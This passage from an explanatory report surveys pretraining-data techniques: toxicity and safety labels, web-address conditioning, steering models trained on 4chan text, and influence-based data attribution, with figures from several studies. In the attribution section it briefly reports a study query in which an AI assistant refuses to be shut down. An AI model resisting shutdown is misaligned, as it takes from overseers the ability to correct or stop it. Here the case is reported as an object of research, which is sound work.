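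*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reported a similar method in the same month. One version adds a toxicity score to the training text, and another, called INST, adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. They cut the probability of toxic output by 54 and 61 percent, respectively, without harming performance on five standard tasks.

Google soon used labels in a much larger model, PaLM 2. According to *Dolma* (2024), Google reported using control tokens (special labels in the training text) to reduce toxicity, but gave few details of the method and did not disclose the size of the corpus. Korbak and colleagues mention that PaLM 2 got good results with labels on only a fraction of its text. So a large developer considered the method practical, though outsiders can't check how much it helped.

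### Rewriting and labelling in *Safety Pretraining*

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined labels with rewritten text. They worked with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and scored 600 billion tokens of web text for safety, from 0 (harmless) to 5. Two classifiers scored each passage, and the team used the higher score.

A language model wrote safer versions of pages with scores of 1 to 3, producing over 100 billion tokens in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. It turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses. It then rewrote these conversations as articles with a moral lesson.

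Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning marker at a random 5 percent of positions in unsafe passages and never in safe text, so the model learned to expect the marker near harmful content. When the trained model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the marker, and picks from the rest in the usual way. Korbak and colleagues instead ask the model for good text.

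The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with. The researchers measured this after extra training on school mathematics, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safeguards. The last column gives average scores on nine standard tests, where reported.

| Training text | Harmful requests answered | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| All web text, unlabelled | 38.8 | 42.8 |
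| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1 | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| Plus warning markers | 8.4 | – |

Deleting everything unsafe made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because it had never seen anything it should refuse. The markers then helped a great deal, but they had to be there from the start. When the researchers added them only after pretraining, the model still complied with about 30 percent of the requests.

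These results don't show what labels would achieve alone, because the training data combined them with all the rewriting. The paper is also inconsistent about side effects. Its introduction says the model refuses somewhat too many harmless requests, but a later section reports no such problem.

The rewriting can lose facts. In one example, a web page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynching of three Black people in Duluth, Minnesota. The new version is a conversation between a child and a parent. Its opening explains that lynching was connected to racism but leaves out the place, the year and the fact that the victims were Black. It also mentions people hanging from trees, which the original caption doesn't.

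### Web addresses as labels

A label can record where a text came from instead of judging whether it is harmful. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org", in front of its text. The domains come with the crawl, so they needed no classifier. They removed the domains for the last 10 percent of training so that the model would also work without them.

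A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline averaged 56.7 on ten tests. A model trained the usual way scored 55.7 after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. Gao and colleagues found gains for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though they trained the largest on only 80 billion tokens and ran each experiment once.

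Putting Wikipedia's address before a request also made the output several times less toxic than the ordinary model's. The choice of address affected accuracy on a common-sense test. The model answered 60.9 percent of questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent when it began with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Even invented addresses worked if they sounded suitable.

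Random codes improved the model's learning as much as the addresses did. The benefit seems to come from labelling which pages belong together, so nobody has to decide in advance which sites are good. But a developer who wants polite output still has to pick an address, and one who always picks Wikipedia will get the outlook of its contributors. The experiment also started from a corpus that had already been strictly filtered for quality, so it does not show what happens when a developer keeps the pages those filters delete.

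Models can also come to depend on labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested the method on artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. A user who types a brief question without a label might therefore get a worse answer.

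### Adding toxic text without labels

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) went further and tested adding toxic text without labelling it. The researchers trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, which they treated as clean, and varied the share of added 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent of the text. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

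Their reasoning starts from the way a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some of these directions have to overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the overlap as

*E*<sub>*i*</sub> = max<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> |*v*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub>|

where *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, and *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is the direction for any other concept. A value of 0 means that the concept is separate from all others, and 1 means that it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. In a tiny test model, concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more. If toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, a developer who pushes the model away from it may also push it away from something harmless.

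This matters for a technique called steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen's prompts concern 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts consists of unfinished texts that models tend to complete with toxic language. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model.

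| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean text, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean text, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Text labelled with INST | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10 percent 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10 percent 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10 percent 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
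| 10 percent 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic and lost less ability than the clean model did with medium steering. The advantage is smaller when the steering is stronger. At a loss of nearly 2.9, the 4chan model was far less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Li, Chen and colleagues used ToxiGen sentences to study how their models represent toxicity, which may have improved the results on that test.

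The 4chan model with weak steering also beat the labelled model on both sets of prompts. However, INST, as Li, Chen and colleagues describe it, adds no toxic text. The comparison did not include a model trained on labelled 4chan posts, so adding and labelling them might work better still.

Steered models were least toxic when about 10 percent of their training data was 4chan text, so adding more did not always help. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. 4chan is an extreme forum, and it is unclear whether the abuse in an ordinary web crawl would have the same effect.

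### What labelling costs

For a large model, labelling the corpus with a small classifier takes very little computation. Training requires about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, but a classifier that only reads the text requires about two. If the classifier has *M* parameters, the model has *N*, and both read the same *D* tokens once, the cost of labelling as a share of training is

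2*MD* / 6*ND* = *M* / 3*N*

Korbak and colleagues used a toxicity classifier with 124 million parameters, as many as their model, so labelling took about a third as much computation as training. With the same classifier, that share falls as the model grows. Beam's training figures imply about 21 billion active parameters, which would make the share 0.2 percent. Beam was trained on each token 1.73 times, but a developer has to label it only once, so the share would be about 0.1 percent, or some 4,500 of Beam's 4 million processor-hours. Even if the classifier used the processors only a tenth as efficiently, labelling would add about 1 percent to the processor-hours.

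Labelling with a large classifier can take as much compute as training the model. One of the two classifiers Maini and colleagues used has 7 billion parameters. By the same formula, running it over a corpus takes 1.4 times as much compute as training their own model on that text. Gao and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to name the topic of each page, which took about 1,500 processor-hours, roughly as many as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

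The labels also make the corpus longer. A 20-word English sentence has about 27 tokens, so a label before every sentence adds nearly 4 percent. For a model like Beam, training on the extra tokens would cost much more than running the small classifier. One label per page would avoid most of that cost, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences worked substantially better.

People still have to label examples to train the classifier. The one Korbak and colleagues used learned from nearly 2 million human-labelled online comments. Labelling them is a lot of work, but the work does not grow with the corpus, and other developers can reuse the result.

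### What the labels can't fix

Labelling shares the faults of filtering because it uses the same classifiers. Toxicity classifiers are known to misjudge some dialects and some mentions of minorities. If one labels a harmless page in African American English as bad, the page stays in the corpus and the model still learns the dialect. But the model also learns to associate the dialect with insults, and will tend to avoid it when a developer requests good text. For speakers of the dialect, the result could be much the same as deletion, but it is easier to reverse because a developer can change the label used in a request without training a new model.

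Maini and colleagues chose to flag too much rather than too little. While testing classifiers, they found that one language model gave a score of 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses because it opened with a joke about the Earth ending in a ball of fire, which the model classed as suggesting self-harm. They rejected that model, but their final pair of classifiers still scored many harmless pages too high. Labelling keeps these pages, which filtering would have deleted, but teaches the model being trained to treat them with caution.

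Somebody also has to decide what the labels mean. Korbak and colleagues adopted a definition of toxicity that covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that might make someone leave a discussion. People who enjoy arguing would set the limit elsewhere. In *Safety Pretraining*, a language model wrote the moral lessons, so the company that trained that model partly chose the values. And a label on a single sentence can't capture a bias spread over millions of polite ones, such as the difference in tone that Dodge and colleagues measured in C4.

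Conditional training leaves the harmful content in the model. If a company publishes the model for anyone to download, users can ask it for harmful text, which training has made it good at producing. This may be tolerable for insults, since most models can produce them anyway, but deletion is clearly safer for the dangerous biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed.

Labelling private data also leaves it in the corpus. Korbak and colleagues got their model to write fewer personal details, but they still trained it on all the personal details in their data. A stranger whose phone number is labelled never agreed to its use. Developers have to delete some material in any case, because keeping it is illegal.

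### Conditional training on the five tests

Conditional training needs no new text and recovers some of what filters remove. At the strictest setting that Longpre and colleagues tried, filtering removed 39 percent of C4. Labelling text with a small classifier adds little computation when the model being trained is large, and the web addresses that Gao and colleagues used as labels take no computation to produce.

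The results on capability are good but come from fairly small models. Labelling text for toxicity or safety lowered scores little or not at all on most tests, in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Labelling text with its web address improved models with up to 8 billion. PaLM 2 is the only evidence that labelling has been used at a much larger scale, and Google did not publish enough to judge the effect of the labels.

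Conditional training clearly reduces abusive output, and it keeps text by and about minorities that a filter would delete. None of these experiments measured whether the model then uses that text fairly or writes well in minority dialects. Conditional training also does not address complaints about consent and privacy.

Conditional training keeps the whole scraped corpus, so it fails the test of independence completely. As with repairs to a filter, this failure matters only to critics who object to the scraping itself.

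## Tracing model behaviour back to training documents

Filters and labels both depend on a classifier's assessment of a passage's text. Data attribution instead estimates how a training document changed the model. With a good estimate, a developer could keep a home inspector's clumsily written page because it improved the model, and drop a polished page because it made the model more prejudiced. Attribution would replace the quality classifier, but developers would still scrape the web. Some researchers also hope it could let the owners of text control the use of their work or charge for it.

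### The influence estimate

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it and compare the results. Nobody can do that for billions of documents. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model:

*I* = −∇*L*(*q*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*d*)

Here *d* is the training document, *q* is the query (the output that someone wants to explain, such as an insult), and *L* is the loss.

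The last term, ∇*L*(*d*), is the gradient of the loss on the document. It is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The first term is the corresponding gradient for the query. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a change that makes the model better at predicting the document also makes it more likely to produce the insult.

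The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the corpus constrains the parameters tightly, so one more document can hardly move them. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*<sup>−1</sup>, therefore shrinks the estimated effect in those directions and enlarges it in flatter ones. The minus sign makes the result negative when the document lowers the loss on the query.

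Suppose a model has only one parameter, the query's gradient is 2, the document's gradient is 3 and the curvature is 6. The document's influence on the query's loss is −(2 × 3)/6 = −1. In a corpus of a million documents, adding another copy of this one would lower that loss by about 0.000001. If the curvature were 0.6, the effect would be ten times as large.

The formula assumes that training has reached a unique lowest point of the loss, which is not true of large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore reinterpret the estimate as approximating what would happen if the finished model trained on the document while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. They expect it to miss larger reorganisations of the model during training.

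### Storing a gradient for every document

The gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes for each document at 4 bytes per value. The gradients for ten billion documents would take up 320 million terabytes. The full Hessian is no easier to handle, since it has a value for every pair of parameters, or 64 quintillion values in all.

Researchers approximate the Hessian and compress the gradients. One compression method, random projection, replaces the billions of values in each gradient with far fewer randomly weighted sums, which roughly preserves how closely two gradients agree. With 65,536 sums of 2 bytes each, the compressed gradient for one document takes up 131 kilobytes. Those for ten billion documents take up about 1.3 petabytes, which a large company could store.

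Compression saves storage, but the developer still has to calculate each document's gradient, which takes about as much computation as training on the document once. Building an exact index of the whole corpus therefore takes roughly as much computation as another pass of training, although the index can then serve any number of queries.

"Data Shapley in One Training Run" (2024), by Jiachen Wang and colleagues, avoids the second pass by adding up each document's contribution at each training step. This takes little extra time. But the developer has to choose which behaviour to measure before training begins, and people often discover a harmful behaviour afterwards.

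### From 52 billion parameters to a whole corpus

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with tens of billions of parameters. They studied four models, the largest with 52 billion. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and for some queries they first narrowed it to 10,000 passages with a keyword search.

In one query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepare to leave their lonely computer behind. Another top passage was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. A filter looking for text about disobedient AI assistants might have missed most of these top passages.

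Grosse and colleagues also found that the influence on a typical output was spread across a great many passages. A few had far more influence than most, but not enough to account for the output by themselves, so deleting the ten most influential might change very little.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched an entire corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, which has 160 billion tokens by their count, and used a method called TrackStar to compress the gradients of all 365 million passages to 65,536 values each. The index took up 87 terabytes, which is over 130 times the size of C4 at four bytes of text per token. The text index by Xu and colleagues is smaller than the text it covers.

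The corpus was also small by current standards. Droste and colleagues trained Soofi S on about 170 times as many tokens. With the same index size per token, an index of that training data would take up about 15 petabytes, or less if each repeated passage had only one entry.

Chang and colleagues traced 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located. At least one of TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact in 51.5 percent of cases, compared with 84.5 percent for an ordinary keyword search. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer over 2.5 times as much as the keyword search's passages did.

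This suggests that the passages that most affect the model's answer often don't state the fact. A passage can also make an answer more likely by repeating a name or supporting a guess. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, TrackStar found a passage saying that he was born in Amsterdam. Some results were noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics. The extra training step also measures a passage's effect on a finished model, which may differ from its effect months earlier.

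### Matching the words of an output

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output back to trillions of training tokens. It looks for long stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training text, then ranks the documents that contain them. It doesn't estimate influence, which makes it much faster than methods that do. The team included Yanai Elazar and Jesse Dodge, who had both led audits of web corpora.

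Exact matching works well for copied text but poorly for copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, and on snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points below another method's.

Matching also reveals little about how a model reached a judgement. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 percent were in the model's written reasoning and only about 1 percent in the decision. A prejudiced decision may be a single word that appears in millions of documents.

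### How accurate the estimates are

Attribution is hard to test because researchers seldom know which documents taught a model something. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) solves this with a benchmark of invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), including Anna Rogers, tested influence functions on real text. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. They then took the cases that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

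With the largest set, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property for phrases like "There are few cars". The best figure was about 50 percent for two other constructions, and 30 percent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Keyword search got a perfect score on reflexives because it only had to find the pronoun.

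For facts, at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. For the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences found by one method mentioned only one half.

These scores came from comparing each correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one. Someone investigating a real output would rarely have such a pair, and for two of the four constructions the correct sentence alone was not enough. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once, although influence estimates can change when training is repeated with different random choices.

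Their experiment also shows how hard it can be to remove knowledge by deleting its apparent source. Their Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts they considered. They deleted the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, and those that mentioned just one half unless that half was very common. The retrained model lost only 261 of the facts. It may have guessed some of the others from related facts or from how common an answer was.

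Different attribution methods can also produce different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company in a dispute over its training data would have an obvious reason to do this.

### Using attribution to reduce toxic output

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried to reduce toxic output by deleting training documents, with little success. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit, estimated each document's influence on toxic output, deleted the most influential documents and retrained the model. Deleting up to 10 percent of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half reduced it by 33 percent but raised the model's perplexity by 21 percent.

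Many of the documents had scored high because of harmless words such as "the", and long documents could contain a few toxic words among thousands of ordinary ones. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on non-toxic output. They left the documents in the corpus but trained the model to make the 2 percent of tokens they selected less likely.

The table shows their results for a model with 1 billion parameters. Both toxicity scores run from 0 to 1. Each is the score of the most toxic of 25 responses to a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Implicit toxicity includes stereotypes and veiled insults. The last column gives the percentage of passages whose final word the model predicted correctly.

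| Training method | Toxicity | Implicit toxicity | Perplexity | Final word correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.585 | 0.548 | 18.7 | 50.9 |
| Deleting documents with listed words | 0.458 | 0.450 | 18.5 | 49.8 |
| Deleting documents a classifier flags | 0.375 | 0.404 | 18.6 | 49.1 |
| IF-GUIDE | 0.118 | 0.245 | 22.2 | 46.4 |

IF-GUIDE reduced toxicity far more than either filter, but it also noticeably reduced the model's ability. Unlike the filters, it selects text by influence and penalises tokens instead of deleting documents, so the comparison doesn't show how much attribution contributed. Testing that would require applying the same penalty to tokens chosen by an ordinary classifier. Korbak and colleagues' unlikelihood training, a similar penalty guided by a classifier, had done less well overall than labelling.

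IF-GUIDE also relies on a classifier. Coalson and colleagues used a toxicity classifier called Detoxify to choose the examples of toxic output they traced and to grade the results. Like labelling, IF-GUIDE could therefore teach a model to avoid a dialect that the classifier misclassifies as abuse. A second classifier, made for implicit toxicity, confirmed the improvement, but it too depends on somebody's definition of harm.

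*DATE-LM* (2025) reports a smaller trial that compared attribution with a safety classifier more directly, by removing the 30 training examples that each method rated most unsafe and then retraining the model. In one setting, removing the examples chosen by attribution made the model safer than removing those chosen by the classifier. Thirty examples are very few compared with a pretraining corpus, so this is weak evidence about filtering the web.

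### Selecting text by its estimated effect

Developers could also use attribution to make models more capable. "DsDm" (2024), by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, selects the documents estimated to most improve a model on chosen tasks. It reported matching baseline methods that used about twice as much computation. In the same study, choosing text that resembled supposedly high-quality sources worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse.

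That quality classifier was a weak baseline. Li and colleagues later built a much better one, so a method that beats the older classifier may not beat theirs. Selecting documents by their estimated effect can also favour the tasks used to measure that effect. For example, a developer who measured it only with English exam questions would have no reason to keep much Danish text.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a document's value depends on what the model already knows. Text that taught an early skill may be redundant later, while a difficult text may become useful only after the model has learned the basics. A ranking made for one training run may therefore be a poor guide to the next. Some methods keep updating the ranking during training, or train a small model to predict influence with less computation.

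Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to find out which properties make text useful, then building a classifier that can detect those properties in new text with little compute. They report no experiments, but they say their proposal would fail if criteria found through attribution did not beat ordinary classifiers on new text when both used the same total compute, including the compute needed to calculate influence. If their proposal works, attribution will improve quality classifiers instead of replacing them.

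### Letting owners add and withdraw text

The owner of a text may want to decide how a model uses it, regardless of how the text affects test scores. Andrew Trask, who founded the privacy organisation OpenMined, calls one version of this "attribution-based control". Data owners would decide which of a model's outputs their data may support, and users would decide which sources to rely on. Unlike an opt-out before training, which owners decide on only once, this control would continue after training. An ordinary model can't provide it because every document changes the same parameters.

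*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model that keeps each data owner's contribution separate. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of several modules. Each owner trains a module on its own text without sharing that text. The developer then combines these modules with one trained on public data, and doesn't need to train further on everyone's text. If an owner later withdraws, its module can be removed and the rest of the model still works.

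The largest version has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token. On 31 tasks, combining the public module with those from other owners improved results by an average of 41 percent over the public module alone. This shows that the owners' text is useful, but it doesn't show that the design performs as well as a model trained on all the text together.

Removing a module is much more reliable than estimating which documents to delete, since the developer knows exactly which parameters the owner's text produced. But if the same text was on the public web, the public module may have learned it too. The design also suits a newspaper publisher better than a blogger, because each module has billions of parameters and giving one to every writer would be impossible. Many writers could share a module, but then somebody would have to govern it for them, as Te Hiku Media does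 for Māori speech recordings.

Influence estimates could in principle help smaller contributors by determining how much to pay each of them. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) discusses paying suppliers in proportion to their text's influence. Because only the company may be able to afford the calculation, the paper proposes a way for an outsider to check the company's figures. The number of models the outsider must train does not grow with the size of the dataset, but retraining even one leading model would cost more than most writers could pay.

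Such a check can catch a company that reports false estimates, but writers also need the estimates to measure the right thing. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that current estimates could lead to unfair payments or misplaced blame. A writer whose page states a fact clearly might earn less than one whose page repeats a name. Payment also doesn't settle whether the company was allowed to use the text. Matlin and colleagues say that a measured contribution never gives a company permission to train on contested data.

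### Attribution and FlexOlmo on the five tests

Attribution adds no text, so it provides only as much training data as the corpus it starts from. It might recover useful pages that quality filters now discard. FlexOlmo could add private text that crawlers can't reach, but nobody has shown that enough owners would contribute to reach trillions of tokens.

The computing time depends on the size of the model that calculates the influence scores. Coalson and colleagues needed 145 hours on one H100 processor to score a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model, and 7.5 hours with a smaller model and some shortcuts. At those rates, scoring 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 million processor-hours with the first method or 110,000 with the second. The second figure is under 3 percent of what Reflection used to pretrain Beam, though on older chips. However, they tested scoring models only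 up to about seven times smaller than the model they were training. It is unknown whether a tiny model can predict what will influence one the size of Beam.

DsDm and FlexOlmo both report capability gains, but neither has shown an advantage over a model of equal size trained on well-filtered web text at the same total cost.

IF-GUIDE gives some evidence that attribution can help reduce abusive output, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Attribution would help less with the diffuse bias that Dodge and colleagues measured in C4, since a developer could hardly delete every document that contributed a little. Someone also has to define the bias and write queries that reveal it before any method can trace it. FlexOlmo addresses the lack of consent, but only for data owners who train a module.

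Attribution fails the test of independence for the same reason as labelling. FlexOlmo could pass if its public module were trained only on openly licensed text. A model like Comma might serve as that module, and data owners could train their own modules on some of the everyday writing that open licences rarely cover.
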